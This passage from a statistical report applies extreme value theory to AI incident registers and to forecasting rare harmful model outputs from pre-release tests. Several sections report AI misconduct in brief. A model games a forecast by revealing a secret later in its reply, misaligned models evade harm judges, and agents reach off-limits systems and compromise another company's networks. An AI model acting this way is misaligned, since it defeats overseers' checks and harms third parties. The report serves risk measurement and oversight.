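Choosing the threshold also adds uncertainty that analysts usually leave out. In one of Murphy and colleagues' simulations, 95% intervals contained the true level only 79% to 83% of the time, because the calculation treated the chosen threshold as certain. Choosing the threshold again in every resample raised the coverage to about 95% and made the intervals roughly 50% to 60% wider. With data from a normal distribution, which approaches the theoretical limit very slowly, even the wider intervals contained the true value only 76% to 87% of the time.

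### How little a short record shows

Suppose an authority has one complete year of data and takes the worst incident as its estimate of the one-year level. Mackay and Jonathan, in *Sampling Properties and Empirical Estimates of Extreme Events*, derive how far off this can be. For a Poisson process, the chance that a year passes without any event above the T-year level is e^(−1/T). This is also the chance that the worst event of the year has a true return period shorter than T. Setting it to 5%, 50% and 95% gives return periods of

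- 4 months
- 1.44 years
- 19.5 years

The worst incident of a single year could easily be of a size that occurs, on average, three times a year or once in two decades. These frequencies are the ends of a 90% interval that doesn't depend on the distribution of severities. In the invented register with k = 0.5, the interval runs from $4 million to $38 million, while the true one-year level is $7.9 million.

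A curve fitted to all 20 incidents would give a better estimate than the largest incident alone, but one year of data would still be too little for a reliable one. The standard error would be nearly $4 million by the same approximation as before, though that approximation is doubtful with so few incidents.

Estimates from counting incidents improve slowly as the record grows. Mackay and Jonathan calculate that getting a 90% interval whose top is about a quarter above its bottom takes a record about 200 times as long as the return period, or about 200 years for a one-year level. Twenty developers could together supply 200 company-years in a decade, and their pooled record would give the one-year level for a typical developer.

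Pooling only works if the developers are similar and their incidents are independent, and neither is certain. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* points out that an AI agent which never leaks customer data or makes unauthorised payments, even under sustained attack, has a much shorter tail than an agent that does. Industry-wide loss tables would average the two. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) considers the failure of a foundation model, a general model that many companies build products on. Every insured company using it would have a claim at once. If analysts grouped these claims as one event, the register would contain far fewer events than it first appeared to, and twenty companies built on the same model would supply far fewer than 200 independent company-years.

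A record with no events can also be used to put an upper bound on the rate of incidents. If incidents exceed some severity at a true rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in n years is e^(−λn). This chance falls to 5% when λ is 2.996/n, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n.

| Years without an exceedance | 95% upper bound on the yearly rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.3 |
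| 150 | 0.02 |

After one year without a death, an authority can't rule out a true rate of nearly three fatal incidents a year. It needs three years without a death to say with 95% confidence that fatal incidents happen less than once a year, and 150 years to say that they happen less than once in fifty years. Both conclusions assume that the register would have recorded any fatal incident and that the rate stayed constant, which is hard to believe for AI even over three years.

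### A test with turbine loads

Wind engineers have tested how often estimates of this kind lead to wrong decisions. Van Eijk and colleagues knew from their 96 simulated years that the true fifty-year load on the tower was 115 meganewton-metres, to within about 2%. To imitate a designer with a small budget, they drew 1,000 ten-minute maxima at random, equivalent to about a week of operation, fitted a curve to the largest of them and extended it to fifty years. They did this 1,000 times.

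The designer had to decide whether a new tower wall would reduce the fifty-year stress compared with an existing wall, which was 35 millimetres thick and had a known load. The true load was the same for both, so a thicker wall would reduce the stress. The designer wrongly accepted a wall 10% thinner in 18% of trials and wrongly rejected one 10% thicker in 47%. Reducing these false rejections to 10% required more than 100,000 simulations, equivalent to about two years of operation.

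Estimating a fifty-year level from a week of data is harder than estimating a one-year level from a ten-year register, because fifty years is about 2,600 times as long as a week. It is closer to estimating a fifty-year AI failure from an authority's first months of data. Turbine designers still have to make such estimates. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) report in *FastLE* that the standard's method needs at least 558 ten-minute simulations for their turbine. That is less than four days of operation, although they extract 20 separate peaks from each simulation.

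Van Eijk and colleagues also found that, in small samples, a curve with its shape parameter fixed at zero was more reliable than one with an estimated shape, even though the true tail was slightly heavier. With only a handful of points in the tail, the estimated shape can take almost any value, so a fixed value that is nearly right leads to smaller errors. Fixing the shape at zero would be reckless for AI losses if they resemble cyber losses, but the analyst could instead fix it at a value taken from a similar field.

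Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, proposes starting with the known distribution for a comparable system without AI, such as the time that conventional warehouse robots take to pick an item, and adding a small probability of an extreme failure, drawn from a generalised Pareto distribution with a positive shape parameter. Experts choose the probability and the shape parameter, and revise both as data on the AI system come in. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) addresses a related problem, how far losses across many customers coincide in a catastrophe. It finds no AI loss data frequent enough to estimate this directly, and suggests using data on cloud outages and attacks on software supply chains instead.

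There is also a theoretical reason not to assume k = 0. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) shows that if losses jump in a certain way when some quantity passes a critical point, their tail will be approximately Pareto, and therefore heavy. This result doesn't give a value for k, and a value borrowed from elsewhere would also be a guess, but the one-year level depends less on k than the levels for longer return periods do.

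### Accidents and misuse in one record

The turbine data had another complication. When van Eijk and colleagues plotted the loads against their return periods, the curve had a distinct bend, which they called a knee. They traced the highest 10% of loads mostly to wind speeds well above the one at which the turbine reaches full power, where the controller's response to sudden lulls produces unusually large loads. The rest came from ordinary operation.

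A single curve cannot follow such a bend. When the team fitted a curve with a shape of zero to all the data, it sometimes overestimated the fifty-year load by more than 100%. A more flexible curve often levelled off towards a maximum and gave too low a load. They got more reliable results by fitting only the loads above the bend.

AI incident records probably have a similar bend, because they mix accidents with deliberate misuse. MIT's *incident timeline*, which classifies incidents from the AI Incident Database, shows the share of intentional incidents rising every year from 2021 to 2025. Intentional harm may well have a heavier tail. A fraudster whose method works will repeat it and look for richer victims, whereas people usually try to stop an accident once they notice it.

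One remedy is to model each process separately and add the rates, as Dell'Aira and colleagues do for floods. Suppose the 20 yearly incidents in the invented register are 18 accidents, with k = 0 and a scale of $1 million, and two cases of misuse, with k = 1 and a scale of $5 million. The table gives the resulting levels in millions of dollars.

| | One-year level | Fifty-year level |
|---|---|---|
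| Accidents alone | 3.9 | 7.8 |
| Misuse alone | 6.0 | 496 |
| Both, from separate curves | 6.7 | 496 |
| Both, from one curve with k = 0 and the right median | 4.4 | 8.8 |

The single curve fits most of the incidents well, because most are accidents, but its estimate of the fifty-year level is off by a factor of more than fifty. Its error in the one-year level is much smaller, but an authority that set its threshold at $4.4 million, expecting one report a year, would still receive nearly two.

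Fitting separate curves means estimating the tail from only two cases of misuse a year, or 20 in a decade. Fitting only the incidents above the bend, as the turbine researchers did, would leave fewer than three a year. Using separate curves also assumes that the two processes are independent and that analysts can tell their events apart. Some AI incidents don't fit neatly into either group, such as when an attacker hijacks an agent that a careless company had given access to its bank account.

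### Different estimates from the same data

Even when analysts agree on the data, the threshold and the distribution, they can calculate different return levels. They have only a range of plausible values for the scale and shape, and there are several ways to turn that range into one level. Jonathan and colleagues compare four methods that ocean engineers use. All four give the same level if the parameters are known exactly, at least for long return periods.

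The invented register shows how the four methods differ. Suppose the scale is known to be $1 million, but the shape could be 0, 0.5 or 1 with equal probability. The table shows the methods adapted to one year, with amounts again in millions of dollars.

| Method | One-year level | Fifty-year level |
|---|---|---|
| Find the level that the worst event of the period has a 37% chance of staying below, averaged over the shapes | 6.0 | 41 |
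| Average the shapes and calculate one level | 7.9 | 62 |
| Average the yearly rates of exceedance and find the level at which they equal 1/T | 9.1 | 340 |
| Calculate a level for each shape and average the levels | 10.6 | 360 |

The estimates differ because the level rises increasingly fast as k increases. Averaging the shapes before calculating the level hides this effect, while averaging the levels gives the heaviest tail a lot of influence. The highest estimate is less than twice the lowest for the one-year level, but almost nine times the lowest for the fifty-year level.

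Jonathan and colleagues simulated 100,000 samples at each of several sizes, with the light tails typical of ocean waves, and compared the estimates with the true levels. The first two methods in the table gave estimates that were too low. The third, in their version for annual maxima, gave estimates that were too high, in some cases by around 20%. Averaging the levels gave estimates within about 5% of the true level for most shapes, and they consider it probably the best method overall. But with tails as heavy as those of cyber losses, a few extreme values of k could dominate the average, so their recommendation may not apply to AI incidents.

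They also stress that the best method depends on which error matters. An engineer may care most about the level itself, or about the probability that a wave exceeds it. An authority setting a reporting threshold would mainly want to know how many reports to expect. This favours the third method because, given what the authority knows, the expected number of reports above $9.1 million is exactly one a year. The authority should choose a method before it sees the results, because otherwise a developer that wants a higher threshold could pick a respectable method that gives one.

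### Estimates made after a disaster

The timing of the calculation can also bias the estimate. Authorities tend to commission a new analysis just after a disaster. *Inference for extreme values under threshold-based stopping rules* (Barlow, Sherlock and Tawn, 2019) studies this problem using the River Lune in north-west England. In December 2015 the river reached 1,740 cubic metres a second, the highest flow ever measured on a British river. The data up to 2014 implied that this was rarer than a thousand-year flood, but including 2015 made it roughly a two-hundred-year flood.

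When a disaster prompts an analysis, a record that ends with that disaster contains more extreme events than a typical record of the same length, so it makes extremes look too common. Leaving out the disaster makes them look too rare and discards the most informative observation. Barlow and colleagues developed estimates that account for why the analysis was done, but these require a description of what would have triggered it, and few authorities have a written rule for that.

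A one-year level estimated from a long register would be much less sensitive to a single catastrophe. With ten years of data, the estimate is the tenth-largest incident, so a catastrophe at the end of the period would move it to the incident previously ranked ninth. With k = 0.5, this would typically raise the estimate from about $7.9 million to $8.4 million, however large the catastrophe was. In a one-year register, the catastrophe would become the estimate. An authority can avoid most of the bias by fixing the dates for recalculating the level in advance.

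## Estimating rare failures from tests before release

A new model has no incident record, and even a year of incidents is too little to estimate a one-year return level reliably. Tests produce data much faster, because a developer can run thousands of queries before release and check every answer, but they may still miss the worst failures. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* that people use language models so much that behaviour never seen in development is likely to appear after release. If a model misbehaves once in a million answers, a test of 1,000 answers will almost certainly miss it, but a service that answers a billion queries a day will produce it about a thousand times a day.

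Turbine designers estimate a fifty-year load from a few days of simulated operation by extrapolating from the largest loads. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) does something similar for language models, measuring how close each test query comes to causing a failure and extrapolating from the queries that come closest.

### The elicitation probability

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can refuse a dangerous request 999 times and comply the next time. A query's elicitation probability, p, is the chance that the model responds to it with a specified unwanted behaviour. A developer can estimate p by sampling many answers to the query and calculating the share that show the behaviour. If the developer samples only one answer per query, a query with a p of one in a thousand will usually look as safe as one with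 a p of one in a trillion.

Models often have a small but nonzero probability of responding harmfully to a request. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests, without trying to get around their safety training. Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer, and at least once to 74% of them when it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each.

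### Extending a line to more queries

The method of Jones and colleagues has five steps.

1. Estimate p for each of m test queries.
2. Convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), which increases with p and has no upper or lower limit.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate the survival probability of each, meaning the fraction of all such queries that would score higher. In a test of 1,000 queries, this is about 1/1,000 for the highest score and 1/100 for the tenth.
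4. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of the survival probability against the score.
5. Extend the line until the survival probability is 1/n, and convert the score at that point back to a probability.

One query in n exceeds the resulting elicitation probability. Jones and colleagues call this value a quantile, but it is also a return level, with a period of n queries instead of a number of years. Each query corresponds to a ten-minute interval in the turbine calculation. Fitting the straight line amounts to fitting a generalised Pareto distribution with a shape parameter of zero to the scores above roughly the tenth highest.

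On this line, every tenfold increase in n multiplies the logarithm of p by the same factor. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has a p above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a p above one in 10,000. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, so the forecast multiplies it by two-thirds again for each further tenfold increase in n.

| Number of queries, n | Elicitation probability exceeded by one query in n | Basis |
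|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | test |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | test |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | forecast |
| 1 million | 6.5% | forecast |
| 100 million | 30% | forecast |
| 1 trillion | 79% | forecast |

No query in this test came close to causing a failure reliably, but the forecast is that a million queries would include one that causes a failure about one time in fifteen.

The forecast is sensitive to the few points that determine the line. If one test query in 1,000 had exceeded a p of 0.003% instead of 0.01%, the forecast for a million queries would be 1.2% instead of 6.5%, and the return period for exceeding 6.5% would be about 55 million queries instead of one million.

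### How accurate the forecasts were

For their main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a language model write up to 100,000 queries seeking dangerous chemical or biological information on each of 19 topics. They used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the highest probability of a harmful answer among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two Claude models from 2024 and their base models. Sampling enough answers would have taken too much computation, so they mostly calculated the exact probability that the model would write one particular harmful sentence.

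The comparison method fits a normal distribution to the scores of all the test queries, which is the same as assuming that −log p is log-normal. Ordinary queries therefore determine most of the fit. The table gives each method's average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

| Quantity forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Highest p among n queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
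| Share of queries with p above a fixed value | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The line's forecast of the highest p was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, while the log-normal fit was too low in 72%. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give a developer false confidence.

The forecasts missed by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, although 72% were within a factor of ten. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Many of these misses probably concern sentences that the model was extremely unlikely to write, where the difference between 10⁻¹² and 10⁻¹⁶ has no practical importance. The average error in p itself was below 0.02.

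Increasing the number of test queries from 100 to 1,000 reduced the average error for the highest p from about 2.0 orders of magnitude to 1.3, but barely improved the log-normal fit.

The second row of the table is the most relevant to a reporting threshold. It uses the line in reverse, fixing a level and finding its return period. The log-normal fit does especially badly here because a moderate error in the level becomes a huge error in how often queries exceed it.

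Jones and colleagues ran a smaller experiment in which they sampled 100 to 500 answers per query and counted those that contained a key piece of dangerous information. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but with at most 500 samples they could not measure a p much below 0.2%, which left less room for large errors. In another experiment, the model answered multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, under 100,000 sets of instructions. The average error was 0.06 orders of magnitude, but a model's answers to such questions may not match what it would do in open-ended work.

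### From a number of queries to a year

To turn one of these forecasts into a one-year level, a developer sets n to the number of queries the model will answer in a year. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT, or about 910 billion a year. The number may well be higher now, since OpenAI had over 1 billion active users by July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026).

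In the invented example, the one-year level for 910 billion queries would be a p of about 78%. But 910 billion is nearly a billion times the size of the test, a gap of nine orders of magnitude, and Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts over at most about three. The ten highest scores in a test of 1,000 cover only the range from one in 100 to one in 1,000, so a line fitted across one order of magnitude would have to stay straight for nine more. To stay within the range that Jones and colleagues checked, the developer would need a test of about a billion queries.

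Jones and colleagues reply that true values for billions of queries are too expensive to obtain, but that forecasting them takes only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. The extra distance on the plot is modest, but a bend too slight to see over three orders of magnitude could matter a great deal over nine, and nobody has checked for one over that range.

A developer can reduce the extrapolation needed by counting only relevant queries, as Mengesha and colleagues did for conversations about self-harm. If one ChatGPT message in a million were an attempt to obtain a certain kind of dangerous information, there would be about 910,000 attempts a year. The developer could then forecast the one-year level from a test of 1,000 similar attempts, extrapolating by just under three orders of magnitude. The level in the example would be about 6%. The developer would need a good estimate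 of how common such attempts are, but the level changes slowly with n, the number of attempts. Ten times as many attempts would raise it to about 16%.

This one-year level describes the worst query of a typical year, not the number of failures. If every one of the 910 billion queries had a p of one in a billion, the one-year level would also be one in a billion, but the model would fail about 900 times a year. Jones and colleagues likewise found that the chance of at least one harmful answer can be high even when no single query is likely to produce one. In the invented example, the riskiest 1% of queries would cause about 1.3 failures per million queries, and about three-quarters of these would come from queries with a p below 2%. An authority that wants to know how many reports to expect should therefore ask for the expected number of failures as well as the highest p.

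### Smaller probabilities from fewer samples

All these forecasts start from estimates of p, which require many samples when p is small. If p is one in 10,000, a developer has to sample 10,000 answers on average to see the behaviour once. Doing this for 1,000 queries would take about 10 million answers, and a person or program would have to judge each one.

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, an established method for rare events, to estimate rare failures with fewer samples. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then sample from the altered model. To correct for the alteration, they weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

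For example, suppose the original model gives harmful answers once in 10,000 times, the altered model gives them half the time, and the alteration makes every harmful answer 5,000 times as likely. About 250 of 500 samples from the altered model will be harmful, each with a weight of 1/5,000. Their weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the correct p of one in 10,000. With 500 samples from the original model, the developer would probably see no harmful answers.

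In practice the weights vary, and altering the model too strongly produces answers that the original would hardly ever write. Angell and colleagues therefore search for the strength of alteration that gives the most stable estimates. They matched the estimates from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

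The method needs access to the model's internals, which a developer has but an outside authority usually doesn't. It also relies on another language model to judge which answers are harmful. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, the estimate of p can't fall much below one in 10,000, however safe the model is. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges make mistakes and that a capable misaligned model might produce harmful answers that a judge misses.

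Importance sampling can also give estimates that are too low if the definition of harm changes, as it could when a legislature amends a reporting rule. Liu and colleagues tested this with a small story-writing model and a score for toxic content. They estimated the probability of very toxic stories, then lowered the cut-off and reused the samples. The true probability rose from 0.004% to 0.029%, but estimates from the reused samples were about 60% too low for two earlier methods, including that of Angell and colleagues. Both methods had concentrated on stories that met the old definition and produced too few that met only the new one.

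Liu and colleagues propose sampling only from the original model. While the model writes many answers at once, their method periodically pauses, copies the unfinished answers that seem to be heading towards harm, and drops some of the rest. It adjusts the answers' weights so that the estimate remains correct on average. Most versions of the method gave estimates within about 2% of the true value under the widened definition. A developer could also rerun the old methods after every change, but this would require new samples.

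The best method also depends on which errors matter most. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compares ways to estimate probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion in very small models. The paper's own method breaks a rare event into more common steps, much as eight successive one-in-ten chances make one in 100 million. It usually did best when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, but an older method that tends to overestimate could do better when underestimates counted much more. An authority worried about missed failures might reasonably prefer the older method, but it should then expect fewer reports than the estimate implies.

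### Why the line can miss

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) identifies three main sources of error in the forecasts of Jones and colleagues.

The method estimates how rare the highest test scores are by treating the top score in a test of 1,000 as a one-in-1,000 event. On a logarithmic scale, however, such a score is rarer than that on average. This tends to make the forecast too high, which may partly explain why only 34% of the original forecasts were too low.

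The true tail may also be curved. The forecast will usually be too low if the tail is heavier than the straight line, and too high if it is lighter.

The most worrying error comes from a rare kind of query that the test doesn't include. Suppose one query in 10,000 uses a trick that works very well on the model. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing no such query, while 90,000 queries after release would contain about nine. The line fitted to the test would then describe only the ordinary queries. A better formula can't solve this problem, because the ordinary queries may carry no information about the trick. The bend in the turbine loads posed a similar problem, but the turbine data included some points above the bend.

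Schwarzer and Niekum found that forecasts based on real queries could be far too low. They took messages marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and used the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. When they used 44 test messages to forecast the highest such probability among later messages, the forecasts for all eleven open models were too low for at least some numbers of later messages. At the number where each model's forecast was worst, the true highest probability was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

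Forty-four messages is a very small test, and an offensive first word is a crude measure of harm. In a separate analysis with 5,000 test messages, the forecasts for four of five measures were too high on average, including a similar offensive-word measure for one of the same models. A developer therefore can't assume that the forecasts will err in a particular direction.

Schwarzer and Niekum address this by changing the model so that the line fits it. During training, they repeatedly split a set of tasks at random into a small test and a large simulated deployment, use the test to forecast the highest risk scores in the deployment, and adjust the model to reduce the error. The main version of their method ignores any adjustment that would improve the forecast by raising a risk score, because training could otherwise make the model more predictable by making it more dangerous.

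In a game where a language model had to keep a password secret, this method reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 on new passwords. In a simulated maze with rare traps, it reduced the error by a factor of 14, about as much as training the agent to perform better did. Early runs on the WildChat messages damaged the models so badly that most replies in the samples checked were strings of asterisks, and Schwarzer and Niekum do not count those runs as evidence. A gentler version left the models able to answer normally and reduced the error by a factor of 3.2.

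They trained models of at most 8 billion parameters, so the method has not been tested on frontier models. They also warn that a model could learn to score well without becoming safer, for example by revealing the password later in its reply, beyond the part the test covers. They checked longer replies and found no such leaks after training, and they recommend checking for this problem with measurements not used in training. An authority would need to take the same precaution if it relied on a forecast that the developer had trained the model to satisfy.

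### From behaviour to harm

Even a perfect forecast of p would not predict harm, because a model may give dangerous instructions to someone who is only curious or who lacks the materials to use them. The query with the highest p may also concern a less dangerous topic.

Tests can help to estimate the incident rate r in the general return-level formula, but the scale and shape, which describe how severe incidents are, have to come from elsewhere. In the invented register, with 20 incidents a year above $1 million and a shape of 0.5, the one-year level was $7.9 million. Tests might show that a new model misbehaves twice as often as the old one under the same use. If the number of incidents also doubles and their severity is distributed as before, the one-year level rises to $11.6 million. If the new rate of 40 a year could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the level could be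 anywhere from $3 million to $39 million.

Combining test data with incident data is useful because tests can reveal a change in the failure rate before any incidents have happened. But a more capable model may also cause worse harm each time it fails, and a test that only counts failures would not detect this.

Some systems make errors that can be measured on a numerical scale. *New Statistical Framework for Extreme Error Probability in High-Stakes Domains* (Michelucci and Venturini, 2025) applies extreme value theory to the prediction errors of machine-learning models, because average error reveals little about the worst errors. For example, if a model recommends drug doses, a developer could measure each error in milligrams and estimate the error that the model exceeds once in a million recommendations. That estimate is much closer to a return level for harm, although the same overdose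 can be harmless for one patient and fatal for another. The method doesn't extend easily to chatbots or coding agents, because their failures have no common unit.

### Queries that the test did not contain

The forecasts also assume that people will use the model after release the same way the testers did. Small differences in wording can break this assumption. Angell and colleagues had a language model rewrite 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat any safeguards. For one request about spreading prejudice, the probability of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19%.

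Angell and colleagues then used a random 30% of the rewritten requests to predict the highest p among the other 70%, with good results. This is easier than forecasting for a released model, because the second group was little more than twice as large as the first and a random split would normally put versions of the same request in both.

Schwarzer and Niekum tested a larger difference between the test queries and the queries being forecast. They made a forecast from only the mildest attempts to extract a password and compared it with results from the other kinds of attempt. The typical error grew from about 1.8 to 3.7 orders of magnitude. They also proved that two sets of queries can be almost identical by standard measures of overall similarity while their rarest queries differ by any amount. Showing that test queries resemble real ones overall therefore doesn't show that the forecast is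 reliable.

A limit on how much the tail can differ between the test and release would be more useful. If high-scoring queries are at most 100 times as common after release as in the test, the developer can allow for this by forecasting for 100 times as many queries. In the invented example, this would raise the level for a million queries from 6.5% to 30%. However, the factor of 100 is hard to justify.

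Attackers make it especially hard to justify assuming that queries after release will resemble those in the tests, because they change their queries in response to the model and repeat whatever works. An attacker who finds a query with a 6% chance of producing a harmful answer and asks it fifty times has a 95% chance of getting at least one, and can share the query with others. A query forecast to occur once a year could then arrive thousands of times in a week.

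Jones and colleagues say that they did not study such differences, and that attackers may adapt and users may find new applications. They argue that past queries will often represent future ones, so a developer can build the test from earlier use or a limited trial release. This is reasonable for ordinary use in the short term, although OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT for a wider range of tasks over time. The argument is much less convincing for attacks that nobody has invented yet.

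Developers can also search directly for queries that make the model fail. Jones and colleagues argue that such a search may find failures too rare to occur in practice, or may miss real ones by trying the wrong queries. The search can show that an attack exists, but a return level also requires an estimate of how often people will use that attack.

Jones and colleagues' most practical suggestion is to keep forecasting after release. A developer could track the highest p among users' queries, refit the line as data accumulate, and estimate how much longer the model can run at low risk. This would shorten the extrapolation and include new kinds of query soon after they appear. However, the developer would still detect a new attack only after someone had tried it, and would have to estimate p for a large sample of real queries.

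Agents are harder to test this way. Angell and colleagues studied single answers from models that do not reason at length before replying, and they note that longer conversations would require simulating the user's response at each turn. For an agent that works for hours, the simulation would also have to include the files, websites and other software it might encounter, and the forecast would not cover any rare situation the simulation left out.

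## When the rate and severity of incidents change quickly

The return-level formula assumes stationarity, meaning that the rate and severity of incidents do not change over time. For the invented register with a shape of 0.5, this means that 20 incidents a year continue to cost more than $1 million each, and that the scale of the excesses stays at $1 million. The one-year level of $7.9 million, calculated from past incidents, describes next year only if both conditions hold.

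This assumption fails for AI for at least four reasons: people use the systems more, new models can do more, developers add safeguards, and investigators get better at finding failures. The first three change the incidents themselves, while better detection changes only the record of them.

### What is changing

Growing use produces more incidents even if the models are no more dangerous, and some kinds of use have grown very fast. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that chatbot conversations about self-harm tripled in a year. Growth can also make single incidents worse, because a faulty update to a model with twice as many customers may harm twice as many people at once. In the invented register, doubling the number of incidents raises the one-year level from $7.9 million to $11.6 million, while doubling the cost of every incident raises it to $15.9 million.

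The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, has measured a rapid rise in capability by having models attack simulated company networks. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network that AISI estimated would take humans 20 hours. By December, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models had broken into a much better protected network with no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median cost of a successful run was $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI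 had spent five months building the network and had expected it to resist attack for much longer.

The results of these AISI tests suggest that both the rate and the severity of incidents could rise, since a model that can break into a well-protected company can cause losses that earlier models could not. The results don't show how often such attacks will happen, because AISI ran the tests with the models' safeguards off and without active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

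Safeguards have the opposite effect, and a developer can introduce them overnight. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share not refused therefore fell from 41% to 8.5%, almost a fivefold reduction. In another test, instead of solving its assigned task, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get into off-limits systems in 56% of cases, and Astra never did. OpenAI designed this test after agents in an earlier evaluation compromised another company's systems. That incident also led OpenAI to pause some of its training for two weeks. Unlike a storm, a serious AI incident can therefore make later ones less likely.

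A single release can bring both stronger safeguards and greater capability, and their effects on the one-year level can cancel out. Suppose a new model reduces the number of incidents in the invented register from 20 a year to four, but increases the scale from $1 million to $3.5 million. The one-year level rises only from $7.9 million to $8.0 million, so an authority that watched only that level would miss the change. The fifty-year level rises from $62 million to $93 million.

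### More incidents or better detection

Better detection can quickly change a record, as it has for software vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could exploit. Loupia (2026) reports in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* that more than 100,000 were recorded between January and mid-November 2026, over twice the total for 2025. According to the security firm VulnCheck, cited in the article, researchers found most of them with the help of AI. Most of these flaws have not harmed anyone, so they resemble near misses more than incidents.

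*100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports VulnCheck's estimate that the share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit is stable at about 1.4%. With about 48,000 vulnerabilities in 2025 and 100,000 in 2026, a constant share would mean that the number of exploited vulnerabilities also doubled, from roughly 670 to 1,400. If AI had only uncovered flaws that attackers were not using, that number would have stayed the same and the share would have halved. The stable share is therefore poor evidence that only detection has improved.

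Other figures do suggest that detection accounts for much of the rise. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, describes an analysis by the security company Cisco, which found that published vulnerabilities rose by 105% in a year while additions to the US government's list of exploited ones rose by 37%. This implies that the exploited share fell by about a third. Microsoft's monthly releases show a larger gap. They averaged about 100 vulnerabilities a month before June 2026 and listed 1,415 in October, but attackers had exploited just one of those 1,415.

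The disagreement over the share may come from different lists of exploited flaws. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, does not divide the number of exploited flaws by the number published, because more organisations can now issue official vulnerability numbers, which raises the published total without any change in the software. The lists of exploited flaws also give the date a flaw was listed, which can be long after attackers began to use it. There is probably some real growth as well, since Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) finds that AI is changing the pace of both exploitation and discovery.

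An incident register could have the same problem. Suppose the register starts receiving 40 reports a year instead of 20, only because companies have gotten better at noticing losses just above $1 million. The true one-year level is still $7.9 million, but an analyst who updated the rate and kept the old scale and shape would calculate $11.6 million. Refitting the whole curve would avoid most of this error, because the additional small losses would reduce the fitted scale. The analyst could also count only losses so large that companies and the press have always noticed them. If that count stays flat while the total rises, better detection probably explains the increase.

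Growth from better detection also ends. Cisco's researchers expect the surge in vulnerabilities to level off once AI has worked through old code, so a curve fitted to 2026 data would predict far too many for later years.

### Four ways to redefine the level

When the rate changes, "once a year" can mean several things. Suppose the invented register now receives incidents at a rate of 20 a year and this rate doubles every six months, while the scale and shape stay fixed. The rate at which incidents exceed $7.9 million doubles too, from one a year now to two in six months and four in twelve. After t years it is 4^t, so the expected number of exceedances in the next w years is

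N(w) = (4^w − 1)/ln 4

For the coming year this gives 2.2 expected exceedances instead of one. The chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−2.164), or 88.5%. The wait for the first exceedance is longer than w with probability e^(−N(w)), and integrating this over all w gives an average wait of 0.53 years.

The *effective return level* is the level that incidents would exceed once a year if conditions stayed as they are on a given date. TU Delft's *Return Period Under the Nonstationary Assumption* calculates it by putting that date's parameters into the usual formula. In the example, the level is $7.9 million today, $11.6 million in six months and $16.9 million in a year. The level can also depend on a physical quantity instead of the date, which for AI could be the amount of use.

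The *level based on expected waiting time* keeps the average wait for the next exceedance at the stated period. Salas and Obeysekera (2014), in *Revisiting the Concepts of Return Period and Risk*, extend the hydrologists' count of yearly trials to probabilities that change over time. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the chances of an exceedance in each coming year, the first exceedance comes in year x with probability

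(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₓ₋₁) × pₓ

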